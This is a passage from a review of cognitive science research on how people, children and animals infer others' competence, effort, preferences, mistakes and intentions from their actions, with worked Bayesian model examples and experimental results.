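| Both have strength 8 | Each supplies the full 5, and they lift it | Each expects the other to lift it, so neither tries | They share the work and lift it |

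Participants' predictions matched the joint effort model best. They gave pairs some chance of success even after four solo failures, and a higher chance when the pair had more solo successes. Of the three models, only the joint effort model predicted both patterns.

Zimmerman (2025) repeated the study in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Xiang, Vélez & Gershman (2023, JEP:G)*, again with 50 participants, recruited through a different website. After four solo failures, participants put the chance of a joint lift at 43% on average (95% confidence interval 34% to 53%). The effect size d (here, the average answer divided by the standard deviation of the answers) was 1.31, compared with 1.47 in the original. Zimmerman also rewrote all three models in another programming language, and the joint effort model was again the only one to predict both patterns.

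The result seems reliable, but the statistical test behind it is easy to pass, because the average answer only has to be above zero and no answer can be below zero. Zimmerman accepts that the test alone does not justify the model. Participants also disagreed a good deal, since an average of 43 and a d of 1.31 imply a standard deviation of about 33 percentage points. The payment scheme may have contributed to this. One round was chosen at random, and participants could earn a bonus equal to the probability they had given to what happened in that round, so they would earn the most on average by answering 0% or 100%.

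Better evidence for the model comes from how predictions changed across the six contests. However, Zimmerman compared the models by the shape of their predictions and had not yet measured how closely each one fitted the data. In a small reversal not found in the original, participants in the replication thought a pair less likely to succeed when one contestant had lifted the box in both solo rounds than when she had lifted it only for $20. Zimmerman speculates that a modified model from the original paper's supplement might explain this.

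The contestants were stick figures, and participants had no stake in working with them. But Xiang and colleagues report that the framework also captured judgments in two further experiments, in which people chose incentives for collaborators and decided whom to recruit. The framework assumes that strength is fixed, which is reasonable for a three-round contest but not for a job that lasts three years. *Optimizing competence in the service of collaboration* describes four later experiments on whom people choose to train or recruit when workers improve with practice. Someone who fails today but learns faster may then be a better choice than someone who succeeds.

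### Competence from a single answer

Observers can ignore effort when a task takes very little. Someone who is asked which president was in office in 1893 either remembers or does not, and offering a larger prize will hardly help. Mercier, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Who knows what?*, used trivia questions to study how people infer competence from one success or failure. A wrong answer shows ignorance of one fact, and participants had to judge from it how much the person knew about the whole subject.

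In their model, competence (θ) and the difficulty of a question (β) lie on the same scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

P(correct | θ, β) = Φ((θ − β) / ε)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and ε sets how much luck and lapses matter. With ε at 0.7, someone whose competence equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 84% if her competence is 0.7 higher and falls to 16% if it is 0.7 lower. The observer starts with a bell-shaped prior over competence and updates it by Bayes' rule.

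How much a failure matters therefore depends on the question. For their third study, Mercier and colleagues set the mean of the prior to 0.15 and its variance to 0.65. The table shows how one answer changes the estimate of competence with those values and ε at 0.7. Observers expect 88% of people to answer the easy question correctly and 12% to answer the hard one correctly.

| Question | Estimate before | After a correct answer | After a wrong answer |
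|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (β = −2) | 0.15 | 0.18 | −1.30 |
| Hard (β = 2) | 0.15 | 1.45 | 0.09 |

Failing the hard question barely lowers the estimate, because nearly everybody fails it. Failing the easy one lowers it a great deal.

Mercier and colleagues compared the model with two heuristics. Under the threshold heuristic, the observer infers that a person's competence is at least as high as the question's difficulty if she answers correctly, and lower if she doesn't. The observer treats every level consistent with the answer as equally likely. Under the anchor heuristic, the observer places the person's competence a fixed distance above or below the question's difficulty, and expects her to get every question up to that level right and every harder one wrong. Neither heuristic allows for lucky guesses or lapses.

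Participants learned how a person had done on one question and predicted how she would do on 14 others about the same subject, which was American history, superheroes or the solar system. The first study reanalysed data that Dubourg, Morin and Mercier published in 2025, in which the known answer was always correct. In the second study, the known answer could be correct or incorrect. The table gives the share of the variation in participants' average predictions that each model explains.

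| Model | Correct answers only (848 participants) | Correct and wrong answers (772 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 90% | 89% |
| Threshold heuristic | 59% | 36% |
| Anchor heuristic | 39% | 56% |

The Bayesian model has more adjustable parameters than the heuristics, but it also outperformed them on a measure that penalises extra parameters. It fit the data less well when the researchers removed either the bell-shaped prior or the allowance for luck.

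The predictions were also accurate. Mercier and colleagues knew from real quiz results how often people who got one question right or wrong went on to get another right. In the second study, these true probabilities explained 83% of the variation in participants' average predictions, which were slightly more accurate after participants saw a failure than after a success. Individual predictions also tracked the true probabilities, but less closely than the averages, which cancel out individual errors.

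Participants may have done so well because they knew how hard the questions were. Their average estimates of difficulty correlated at 0.95 with the true values, and even the people who scored lowest on the quiz could tell which questions were hard. An observer who cannot judge the difficulty of a task has to infer it from the same failure he is trying to explain. Mercier and colleagues suspect he would change his mind more slowly, because the failure might only mean that the task was hard. A manager who has never written software may be in this position when a programmer misses a deadline.

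People were less systematic when they had to decide what to ask next. In the third study, 296 participants saw a person's answer to one question and picked another question to help them judge how much that person knew. They tended to pick questions that were more informative according to the model, which are usually those the person has about an even chance of answering correctly. But their choices fitted marginally better with a simple rule of asking something hard after a correct answer and something easy after a wrong one. The rule cannot explain why participants also picked harder questions after seeing an answer to a harder question, as the model predicts. Many of the options were almost equally informative, so the study could not distinguish the model from the rule very well.

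### How observers judge cost, and what they miss

All these models need an estimate of how much effort an action takes. In the experiments with puppets, the experimenters told children which box was hard to climb, but observers usually have to judge for themselves. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, argue that people do this by imagining the agent's body and simulating roughly how it and the objects around it would move. They point out that the best route for a person in a wheelchair may differ from the best route for someone walking, so an observer who treats people as points on a map will misjudge the effort a journey takes. Their model, which measures effort as kinetic energy, matched people's judgments about building with blocks and crossing obstacle courses more closely than rival models did. It also outperformed them when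 it used other measures of effort, so the results are stronger evidence that people simulate bodies than that they estimate energy.

Mental work involves less visible movement. Székely and Michael (2023), in *Perceiving others' cognitive effort through movement*, had 462 adults watch someone decipher a captcha, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. Participants consistently rated attempts that took more time as more mentally effortful, but the length of the path and the speed of movement had no consistent effect.

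Time is a poor guide to effort if an observer does not know how skilled the person is, since a slow worker may be trying hard, finding the task difficult or checking her answers. Time can be informative about skill, but people seem to make little use of it. Mercier, de Lanerolle and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Arithmetic Skill from Speed and Accuracy*, first found that people predict others' arithmetic from one answer about as well as they predict trivia knowledge. They then told 354 participants whether the person had a limit of 20 or 40 seconds. A correct answer under the shorter limit should be stronger evidence of skill, and a failure should be weaker evidence of a lack of skill, because the person may have run out of time. In the real quiz results, people who had faced the shorter limit were somewhat more likely to solve other problems than people with the same result under the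 longer one. But the limit made no reliable difference to participants' predictions.

This is weaker evidence of neglect than it first appears. Mercier and colleagues note that the limit carried little information, that participants were already predicting well without it, and that yes-or-no answers could hide small changes of opinion. The design may also have hidden an effect because participants predicted how the person would do on other problems under the same limit. Someone who took a success within 20 seconds as a sign of skill would also have had to allow for the person having only 20 seconds for the next problem, and the two adjustments could cancel out. Children do seem to use speed when it is easier to see. In Leonard, Bennet-Pierre and Gweon (2019), preschoolers judged who was more competent partly by how efficiently each person worked.

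Observers also judge competence by unreliable cues. The impressions people form from faces often correlate poorly with real competence. Mercier and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Breil and others, which found that people judge competence partly by how fast someone talks, which is a weak cue, and by eye contact, which had no correlation with competence.

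## Telling ignorance from preference and from error

The contestants in the box-lifting study knew what they could win, so observers did not have to consider whether anyone was misinformed. Outside such contests, someone who passes up a good thing may not know it is there, may prefer something else, or may have meant to take it and made a mistake. To study how observers tell these explanations apart, researchers have often shown them someone walking towards food.

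### A detour for lunch

Baker and colleagues tested their 2017 model with animations of a student looking for lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck visit his campus, which has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot from his office. He walks past it and round a building until he can see the far spot, where he finds the Lebanese truck. He then turns back and eats at the Korean truck.

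Participants concluded that the student liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner. They inferred this even though the Mexican truck never appears in the animation. The student passes the Korean truck, which shows that he hopes for something better, and then turns back because the Lebanese truck is not what he hoped for.

The walk does not show how much of this was desire and how much was confidence. Suppose that going round the building costs him one unit of effort whatever he finds there. Then he should go if:

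P(Mexican truck is there) × (value of Mexican food − value of Korean food) > 1

He will go if Mexican food is worth two units more to him and he thinks the truck is probably there, or if it is worth twenty units more and he thinks there is one chance in ten that the truck is there. An observer could tell which is true by watching him on a day when he can see both trucks and the Mexican one is farther away. He then knows where both trucks are, so the extra distance he is willing to walk shows how much more he likes Mexican food.

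Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios of this kind. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with their full model and with three simpler ones. The table gives the correlations.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs him nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
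| Cues from his movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

A model that leaves out false beliefs cannot explain why he walked past the Korean truck, so it gets his desires wrong too. This is good evidence that observers infer beliefs and desires together. The model based on movement did about as well as the full model on beliefs, but only after the researchers had fitted ten weights to the ratings. Even then, most of its predictions fell into two clusters.

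The movement-cue model did much worse in a second experiment, in which 176 participants saw someone's route past three food carts and inferred which cart was where. They knew which food he liked best, and that his two favourite carts might be closed. The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with their answers, compared with 0.61 for movement cues. In one scenario, he looked at one cart, moved on and stopped at another. Participants thought the second cart was probably his favourite, but that the first might have been his favourite and closed. He had either not wanted the first cart or been unable to use it, and an observer could tell which by checking whether it was open.

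These experiments reveal less about how people recognise mistakes. Baker and colleagues left five of the first experiment's 78 scenarios out of the analysis because the student's behaviour in them did not fit the assumption that he was rational. The only error their model allows is a random misstep.

### A walker who ends up in the donut shop

Many human errors are more systematic than that. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe Alice, who sets out along the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe. On the way she comes to a donut shop and stops to eat there, although another branch of the same chain is closer to her starting point. Neither wanting a donut all along nor wanting to eat at the cafe easily explains both her route and her stop.

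Evans and colleagues explain her behaviour by hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which the value of a reward falls steeply over a short delay and more slowly after that. A reward after a delay of d keeps 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k is the person's impatience. With k at 1 and the delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so she takes $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind when the thirtieth day comes.

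The same thing can happen on a short walk. Suppose a donut is worth 6 to Alice and lunch at the cafe is worth 11, with k = 1 and the delay measured in minutes.

| Place | Value at the start | Value after four minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 6/(1 + 4) = 1.20 | Behind her |
| Donut shop on the way | 6/(1 + 5) = 1.00 | 6/(1 + 1) = 3.00 |
| Vegetarian cafe | 11/(1 + 7) = 1.38 | 11/(1 + 3) = 2.75 |

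She leaves for the cafe because it is the most attractive option at the start. Four minutes later, she is one minute from the donut shop, which now attracts her more than the cafe.

Evans and colleagues call Alice "Naive" because she does not foresee this. Beth has similar tastes but is "Sophisticated". She knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. With the numbers above, she would accept an eight-minute route, since the cafe would still be worth 1.22 to her at the start. She would not accept a nine-minute route, because the nearer donut shop would then be the better choice.

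In the formal model, an agent chooses by the softmax rule, and the value of an action is:

EU(a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(a′, d + 1)]

U(s, a) is the immediate reward of doing a in situation s, and E[...] is the average value of the action the agent expects to take next, a′. The two types differ only in how they predict a′. The Naive agent expects her future self to weigh the options as she does now, from a distance, while the Sophisticated agent knows that her future self will treat the next moment as the present. If the agent is unsure which restaurants are open, she averages over the possibilities and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule as she walks. Evans and colleagues also give each restaurant one reward on arrival and another a moment later, so that some food can be especially tempting.

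The observer has to infer the agent's beliefs, the utility of each restaurant, her type, her impatience and how noisy her choices are. If we assume that Alice knows the area and likes both branches equally, the model implies that she is either very erratic or Naive. If she is Naive, she must prefer the cafe, but not by too much. In the example above, lunch at the cafe has to be worth more than 9.6, or she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and less than 12, or she would have walked on.

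Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They had already seen the walker go to the cafe twice, and they knew she had accurate information. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, giving the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth. Explanations such as a wish for variety or a liking for long walks scored lower. But participants had few plausible alternatives to temptation, because the instructions had ruled out ignorance and the earlier trips had made a simple preference for donuts unlikely.

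In the second experiment, participants had no earlier trips to help them, and the walker might be misinformed. Thirty-one people wrote their own explanations of Alice's route, and 40 explained Beth's, which now led past a closed noodle shop. They mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs and ordinary preferences. Some thought that Alice did not know about the nearer branch or liked the other one better, and some thought that Beth had been heading for the noodle shop until she found it closed.

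The model ranked these explanations similarly. Temptation produces Alice's route only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, whereas ignorance of the nearer branch produces it for almost anyone who likes donuts. The model and participants agreed on the three best explanations for each route, but this is a modest test because there were only four categories to rank.

In the third experiment, 50 participants saw three trips by the same walker. She ate at the donut chain twice and at the cafe once, when she took Beth's long way round. Asked which she preferred, 54% chose the cafe, and the model gave the cafe a probability of 59%. Evans and colleagues report a margin of 7 percentage points for the human figure, so it could be below half. If each person gave one answer, the usual 95% margin for 50 people would be about 14 points. The two percentages also measure different things, since the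 first is the share of people who chose the cafe and the second is the model's confidence in it. If every participant had been 59% confident in the cafe, all of them might have chosen it. The experiment does show that many people did not judge her preference simply by counting her meals. A model that leaves out temptation roughly does count them, and has to treat her trip to the cafe as noise.

Alice's behaviour on one day is not enough to distinguish between the three main explanations, but two more observations could be. The first is what she does after somebody tells her about the nearer branch. The second is what she does on another day, when she also knows that the second branch is closed.

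| Why she ate at the second branch | She knows about both branches | She also knows that the second is closed |
|---|---|---|
| She did not know about the nearer one | Eats at the nearer one | Eats at the nearer one |
| She prefers the second branch | Eats at the second one | Probably eats at the nearer one |
| She gave in to temptation | Sets out for the cafe and stops at the second one | Eats at the cafe |

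Even these observations help only because the observer assumes that Alice plans in one of a few familiar ways. A theorem about learning values from behaviour implies that he would need some such assumption however many of her lunches he watched. Evans and colleagues chose their assumptions partly by checking that the model's conclusions matched people's. They accept that researchers will need another standard, since people may be wrong about Alice too.

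### Mistaken goals, plans and movements

Alice's plan failed because her preferences shifted. A plan can also fail when a person knows the facts and wants the same thing throughout, for example if she locks herself out because she did not think about her keys. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) distinguish three such mistakes: a person may temporarily confuse her goal with a similar one, plan too few steps ahead, or slip with her hand or foot.

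Their model has a separate step for each. At every moment, the agent has a small chance of swapping her goal for a similar one, or of swapping it back. If her plan has no steps left, she searches for a new one, looking only a limited number of steps ahead and preferring steps that seem to bring her closer to the goal. Finally, she carries out the next step of the plan, with a small chance of doing something else by accident.

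In the first experiment, 18 participants watched an agent move through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one scenario, the agent used a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without collecting the other keys, so it could not open the second. Participants recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that it would never reach it. The model made the same inference because its agent judges distance as if the doors were not there. A standard softmax model, whose agents plan perfectly and make only random missteps, instead shifted towards inferring that the agent wanted the yellow gem, because that was the only one it could still reach without a key.

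In the second experiment, 27 participants guessed which of five words an agent was spelling with lettered blocks. When the agent stacked "paer", participants inferred that the word was "pear". The standard model ranked "reap" higher because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full model's correlation with participants' judgments was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks. Removing any one kind of mistake from the model lowered the correlation.

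The results differ somewhat by type of mistake. In the maze, models that allowed only slips did slightly better than the full model when the agent had slipped. With the blocks, the standard model did well on bad plans, probably because the agent corrected them within a move or two and they looked like slips. So the evidence that observers allow for mistakes is stronger than the evidence that they tell these three kinds apart. Alanqary and colleagues mainly asked participants about goals. When they also asked whether a mistake had occurred, participants noticed 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% of those with the blocks, and never reported one that hadn't happened. But in the block task, participants identified slips as slips only 20% of the time. People can apparently work out what someone was trying to do even when they can't say what kind of mistake that person made.

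How long a mistake lasts can help show what caused it. Alanqary and colleagues point out that someone who turns back for her keys one step from the door may simply have taken a step too many, while someone who turns back at the bus stop probably made a bad plan. Both correct themselves without being told anything. By contrast, a speller who looks over "paer", leaves it and writes it again the next day is more likely to have a false belief about the spelling, which a correction should fix.

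### People who do not know what they like

Observers usually assume that people know their own tastes. In *Beliefs about desires*, Jara-Ettinger, Lydic and colleagues asked whether four- and five-year-olds understand that this is not always true. Two puppets chose the same unfamiliar fruit, such as a rambutan. One had tasted both fruits on offer, and the other had tasted neither. Each experiment had 16 children, and the researchers ran the third one twice.

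| What children knew | What they had to infer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which puppet was new to the fruits | Which said "Yum!" and which said "Yuck!" | 16 of 16 |
| Which puppet was new to the fruits | Which changed its mind | 15 of 16 |
| Which said "Yum!" and which said "Yuck!" | Which was new to the fruit | 12 of 16, twice |
| Which changed its mind | Which was new to the fruit | 13 of 16 |

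The children seem to have understood that a choice shows what someone expects to like, and that only an experienced chooser's expectations are reliable. They could have answered the first question by pairing one good thing (knowing about fruit) with another (liking it), but that would not explain the second result, because changing one's mind is neither good nor bad.

Newcomers may also change their minds because they enjoy trying things. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues accept that this could explain some of their results. An observer could tell these explanations apart by waiting until the puppet has tasted both fruits. If it switched because it had guessed wrong, it should then settle on one of them, but if it likes variety it should keep switching.

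### Inferring how much someone knows

An observer can also infer that someone is knowledgeable without learning what she knows. Aboody and Jara-Ettinger, in *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)*, had adults watch an explorer who could collect a map before searching for treasure. Whether she collects the map does not prove whether she knows where the treasure is, because ignorant people ignore information that is too hard to get, and knowledgeable people often check what they know when checking is easy.

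Suppose the treasure is worth 8 coins, lies in one of four places, and the explorer can dig only once. If she has no idea where it is, an accurate map raises her chance of finding it from one in four to certainty, so the map is worth 6 coins to her. If she has narrowed it down to two places, the map is worth 4 coins, and if she already knows the place, it is worth nothing. If she walks past a map that would take 5 coins' worth of effort to fetch, the observer learns only that she has some idea where to dig. If fetching it would take only one coin's worth of effort, the observer can infer that she knows the exact spot, but still has no idea where that spot is.

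This holds only if she trusts the map. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is blank, it is worth only 3 coins to her even if she knows nothing, so she would leave the 5-coin map where it is. The observer therefore has to infer both what she knows and what she thinks she could learn. He could separate the two by showing her that the map is accurate and putting it at her feet. If she still ignores it, she almost certainly knows where the treasure is.

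*People can infer the magnitude of other people's knowledge* extended this work with graded judgments. In one experiment, participants judged how much an agent knew from her actions, and in another they also judged how much she believed she could learn. Her behaviour never revealed exactly what she knew. A model in which agents weigh the value of information against what it takes to get it captured fine differences between participants' answers, so people seem able to judge roughly how much somebody knows from very little behaviour.

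Children can do something similar by the age of four or five. Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust*, told 64 children that one of two puppets had secretly looked under three cups. One puppet named the animal under a cup and then lifted the cup. The other lifted the cup first and then named the animal. Both did the same things and named the animal correctly, but only the first needed to know the answer in advance. When asked which puppet had peeked, 69% of the children chose the first, and 75% said it was the one who knew what was under the last cup. Both figures are reliably above chance, although a substantial minority of children missed the clue. In a later experiment, the puppets disagreed about what was under the last cup, and children used the same inference to decide whom to believe, without any prompting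 about who knew what.

### Ignorant or unhelpful

Someone who gives a wrong or incomplete answer may not know the right one, or may know it and not want to share it. In *Didn't know, or didn't show?*, Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon had 34 preschoolers rate teachers who demonstrated a toy with four functions. The children had to work out what each teacher knew by watching her explore the toy. They were more lenient towards a teacher who left out functions she had not discovered than towards one who knew all four but showed the same few. Ignorance was only a partial excuse, since no teacher who left something out scored as well as one who knew and showed everything. That is reasonable if the children were rating both how much the learner got from the lesson and how hard the teacher had tried to help.

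Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, model the inference for a child who is learning what objects are called. The child hears a name, ℓ, and has to infer the true name, s, whether the speaker is knowledgeable, k, and whether she is helpful, h:

P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) × P(s) × P(k) × P(h)

A knowledgeable speaker always believes the right name, and an ignorant one believes a name picked at random. A helpful speaker says the name most likely to make the child share the speaker's belief, and an unhelpful one avoids that name.

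Suppose there are four possible names and the child already knows the right one. Shafto and colleagues found that priors of 0.6 for both knowledge and helpfulness best fitted four-year-olds' behaviour. The table uses those priors and simplifies by assuming that speakers never slip and that their knowledge and helpfulness stay the same from one answer to the next.

| Speaker | Prior | Chance of a wrong name | After one wrong name | After six wrong names |
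|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable and helpful | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Knowledgeable and unhelpful | 24% | 100% | 44% | 77% |
| Ignorant and helpful | 24% | 75% | 33% | 14% |
| Ignorant and unhelpful | 16% | 75% | 22% | 9% |

After one wrong name, the speaker is more likely to be ignorant than not. After six, she is probably misleading the child on purpose, because an ignorant speaker would usually have been right at least once by luck. An ignorant speaker is wrong equally often whether or not she means well, so the child can't tell her intentions from her answers.

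The model's predictions correlated at 0.82 with the choices of four-year-olds in four earlier studies. In one of these, by Pasquini and colleagues (2007), children strongly preferred a speaker who was always right to one who was always wrong, but had little preference between one who was right 75% of the time and one who was right 25% of the time. In another, by Mascaro and Sperber (2009), a puppet looked under two cups in front of the child and pointed to the one that supposedly hid a sweet. The experimenter had warned the child that the puppet always told lies, and about 77% of four-year-olds chose the other cup. Shafto and colleagues set the model's priors for this study to match what the children had seen and heard, so its success there is weaker evidence than its success with Pasquini's data.

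Three-year-olds in the same study trusted the liar. Shafto and colleagues suggest that younger children more strongly expect people to be helpful, and the best-fitting prior for helpfulness at that age was 0.9. But they fitted only the helpfulness prior and kept the knowledge prior at the value for four-year-olds, so their analysis could not have shown a change in what children assume about knowledge. They also acknowledge that three-year-olds may not have understood the word "liar".

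Mascaro and Sperber's puppet could not have been ignorant, because the child had watched it look under both cups. The most direct way to tell whether a speaker's wrong answer came from ignorance or ill will is to show her the answer and ask again. This works less well for a speaker who does not care. The model includes no such speaker, since everyone in it is trying either to help or to hinder. An indifferent person might say the first name that came to mind, so her answers would be as unreliable as an ignorant person's. Offering a reward for each right answer would help to distinguish the two, as long as neither could look anything up, because only someone who already knew the names should improve.

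## What infants and toddlers distinguish

Researchers can't ask a nine-month-old why an adult failed to hand over a toy, so they stage the failure and infer what the infant understands from the reaction. By nine months, infants react differently to an adult who won't give them something and one who can't. By about two years, toddlers also seem to make some allowance for difficulty and for honest mistakes. It is less clear how much they understand about the adult's mind, and some related findings have not held up.

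### A toy that never arrives

In *Unwilling versus unable* (Behne, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005), a woman played a game in which she handed toys to an infant. On some trials, the infant watched her fail to hand over a toy for about 30 seconds. Sometimes she was unwilling, and teased the infant with the toy, refused to pass it or played with it herself. On other trials she moved in much the same way but was either trying to hand over the toy, for example holding it out and accidentally dropping it, or distracted.

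The researchers looked for signs of impatience, such as reaching for the toy and looking away, because an infant who has lost patience might either grab the toy or give up on the woman. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient when she was unwilling than when she was unable. Six-month-olds showed no such difference.

A distracted adult could hand over the toy and would probably like to, so her failure is closer to ignorance than to inability. The experiment therefore suggests that infants distinguish unwillingness from other reasons for failing. It is weaker evidence that they distinguish an adult who has forgotten about them from one who cannot hold on to the toy.

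The six-month-olds may have been unable to tell the difference, or they may have noticed it without reaching or looking away. *“Unwilling” versus “Unable”* (Yamamoto, 2021) makes the same distinction for animal research. Wild bonobos almost never use tools to feed, but captive bonobos have used a variety of tools without intensive training, so inability may not be the reason. A later infant study by Marsh, Legerstee and others suggests that six-month-olds do notice the difference. Medical Xpress (2010) reports that when an adult was unwilling, nine-month-olds banged their arms, while six-month-olds frowned and showed other negative emotion. The younger infants also showed more positive emotion when the adult was unable. Marsh suggests that infants cry less and resist more as they become independent. This is plausible, although a study that scores more kinds of behaviour also has more chances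 of finding a difference.

Much younger infants probably could not follow the game at all. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo (2023) ran five experiments with 117 infants and found that three-month-olds do not expect a reach to be aimed at an object rather than at a place. Woo interprets this to mean that they see reaching as purposeful but do not assume what its purpose is. Such an infant might see an adult hold out a toy and not realize that the adult was trying to give it to anyone.

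### Goals or surface cues

These results could mean that infants understand that the woman has a goal, and can tell whether she wants to give them a toy or keep it. But they may instead be reacting to how she looks or sounds. A woman who is teasing may smile or sound playful, while one who has dropped something may look surprised, and perhaps infants just find the teasing behavior more irritating.

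Matching the movements makes it harder to attribute the results to the toy's path. Including several forms of unwillingness also helps, because teasing, refusing and playing have no obvious gesture in common. But the woman's face and voice could still explain the results, since an adult who acts out reluctance convincingly will probably look and sound reluctant.

Infants might also be predicting whether they will get the toy. Someone who keeps dropping it will probably manage to pass it over soon, so it is worth waiting. Infants could learn this from relatives who fumble or tease, without understanding what those relatives want.

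Other experiments give the rich reading some indirect support. Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand that repeatedly reached for one of two objects, and then she swapped the objects' positions. Infants looked longer when the hand reached to the same place for the other object than when it reached to the new place for the same object, which suggests that they expected it to go for the same object. But an infant could keep track of which object a hand goes to without understanding that a person can want to give something away and fail.

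### Chimpanzees, dogs and macaques

Animals cannot answer questions either, and researchers have tried the same method on several species. Call, Hare and colleagues (2004) began with chimpanzees in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*. An experimenter passed them food through a panel, then stopped. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (2022) describes three "unwilling" conditions, in which he stared at the food, ate it or teased the chimpanzee with it. Each had two "unable" counterparts in which the food's movement and the experimenter's gaze were much the same. They found that chimpanzees did more and left earlier when he was unwilling than when he was unable.

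The table compares teasing with clumsiness, when the experimenter drops the food, and with a blocked hole, when the food cannot get through. The chimpanzee results come from a review in Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), *Unwilling or unable?*, and the dog results come from that paper's first experiment. Canteloup and Meunier (2017), in *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, tested Tonkean macaques, a monkey species known for its tolerance.

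| Animals | Teasing compared with clumsiness | Teasing compared with a blocked hole |
|---|---|---|
| 12 chimpanzees | Left sooner, with no clear difference in begging | Begged more, with no clear difference in leaving |
| 48 dogs | Stayed away longer and looked away more | Stayed away less and looked away less |
| 15 Tonkean macaques | Not tested | Grabbed more, begged less and looked away less |

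The dogs gave up more readily on the experimenter behind the blocked hole than on the one who teased them, though only the teasing experimenter was unwilling to feed them. They also went to the side of the enclosure, where food could have passed through the wire mesh. This suggests they were responding partly to where the food might come out.

The macaques spent 35% of the time trying to grab the raisin when the experimenter was teasing them and 14% when a shutter covered the hole. Canteloup and Meunier argue that the macaques could not have been responding only to her movements, because she moved and looked exactly the same way in both conditions. However, a macaque has an obvious reason not to grab through a closed hole, whatever it thinks of the experimenter. Canteloup and Meunier accept that a learned rule about barriers could explain their results.

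Another difficulty is that researchers have taken opposite reactions as evidence of the same understanding. Infants look away more from an unwilling adult than from an unable one, but the macaques looked away less (32% of the time, compared with 47% for the unable one). A difference in either direction means that the infants or macaques noticed something, but further evidence is needed to show that they noticed an intention.

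Some controls narrow the possible explanations. Canteloup and Meunier describe one in which the experimenter put the food down and left. The chimpanzees then did less and left earlier than when he stayed, so their behaviour was not just frustration at seeing food they could not reach. In another study, six capuchin monkeys distinguished unwilling from unable actions by a human, but not by inanimate rods.

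*Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* (2021) found that dogs walked round a barrier sooner to reach an experimenter who was unable to feed them than one who was teasing. But the experimenter had said "ha-ha!" when teasing and "oops!" when clumsy, and clumsy trials left food on the floor. In a later study, Völter and colleagues had their experimenters stay silent, wear a mask and keep a neutral expression, and they placed the dropped food out of reach. Across two experiments with 96 pet dogs, the dogs still waited longer for the clumsy experimenter than for the teasing one. The second experiment also made the two movements more alike, but they could not be identical, so the dogs may have learned elsewhere that a hand that snatches food away is less likely to give them food than one that fumbles.

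The dogs did not favour the clumsy experimenter afterwards, which they might have done if they had concluded that the other was unwilling to feed them. When both women came out and stood still, 47% of the dogs went first to the clumsy one. When each pointed to a bowl, the dogs chose the clumsy one's bowl 46% of the time. Both women had fed the dogs equally often between the failures, and perhaps that mattered more to the dogs.

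### Remembering and finishing an attempt

Toddlers seem to remember who tried to help them. Kristen Dunfield and Valerie Kuhlmeier (2010) introduced 21-month-olds to two women who each held a toy but didn't give it to them. One teased the toddler with the toy, while the other tried to hand it over but lost it. Later, both women reached for an object that had fallen, and the toddler could give it to only one of them. The toddlers tended to help the woman who had tried to give them the toy.

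Both women had left the toddlers without a toy, so the toddlers could not have chosen between them based on the outcome. They might simply have disliked being teased. Even so, they disliked a particular person, and the dislike lasted into a new situation, which is more than the dogs showed.

Andrew Meltzoff (1995) tested whether 18-month-olds could work out what an adult was trying to do when he never succeeded. In one example, the adult pulled at the ends of a small dumbbell, but his hand slipped off each time. Toddlers given the dumbbell tended to pull it apart. They completed such actions about as often as toddlers who had watched the adult succeed, and far more often than toddlers who had only seen him handle the objects. To do this, they had to infer an outcome they had never seen rather than copy the adult's movements.

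One objection is that children may work out what to do from the objects alone. If somebody tugs at both ends of a dumbbell, a child may notice that the ends can come off and not think about what the person wanted. In Meltzoff's second experiment, a mechanical device made the same movements and slipped in the same way. Toddlers who watched the device were much less likely to pull the dumbbell apart than those who watched a person. This favours the rich reading, that toddlers infer what the person wanted, unless the device was so strange that it distracted them from the dumbbell.

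### Is it me or the toy?

When a toy doesn't work for an infant, she doesn't need to consider lack of desire, because she knows she wants it to work. She might be doing something wrong, or something might be wrong with the toy. Gweon and Schulz (2011) studied how infants choose between these two explanations in *16-Month-Olds Rationally Infer Causes of Failed Actions*.

Each infant watched an adult press a button that made a green toy play music. The infant then received her own toy, which never worked. Her parent sat beside her, and a red toy lay on a cloth within reach. She should hand her toy to her parent if she thought she was the problem, or pull the cloth or point to get the red toy if she thought her toy was the problem.

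The first experiment varied which toy the infant received. In the second, all infants received the green toy after seeing it work twice and fail twice. Only the pattern of successes and failures across the adults varied.

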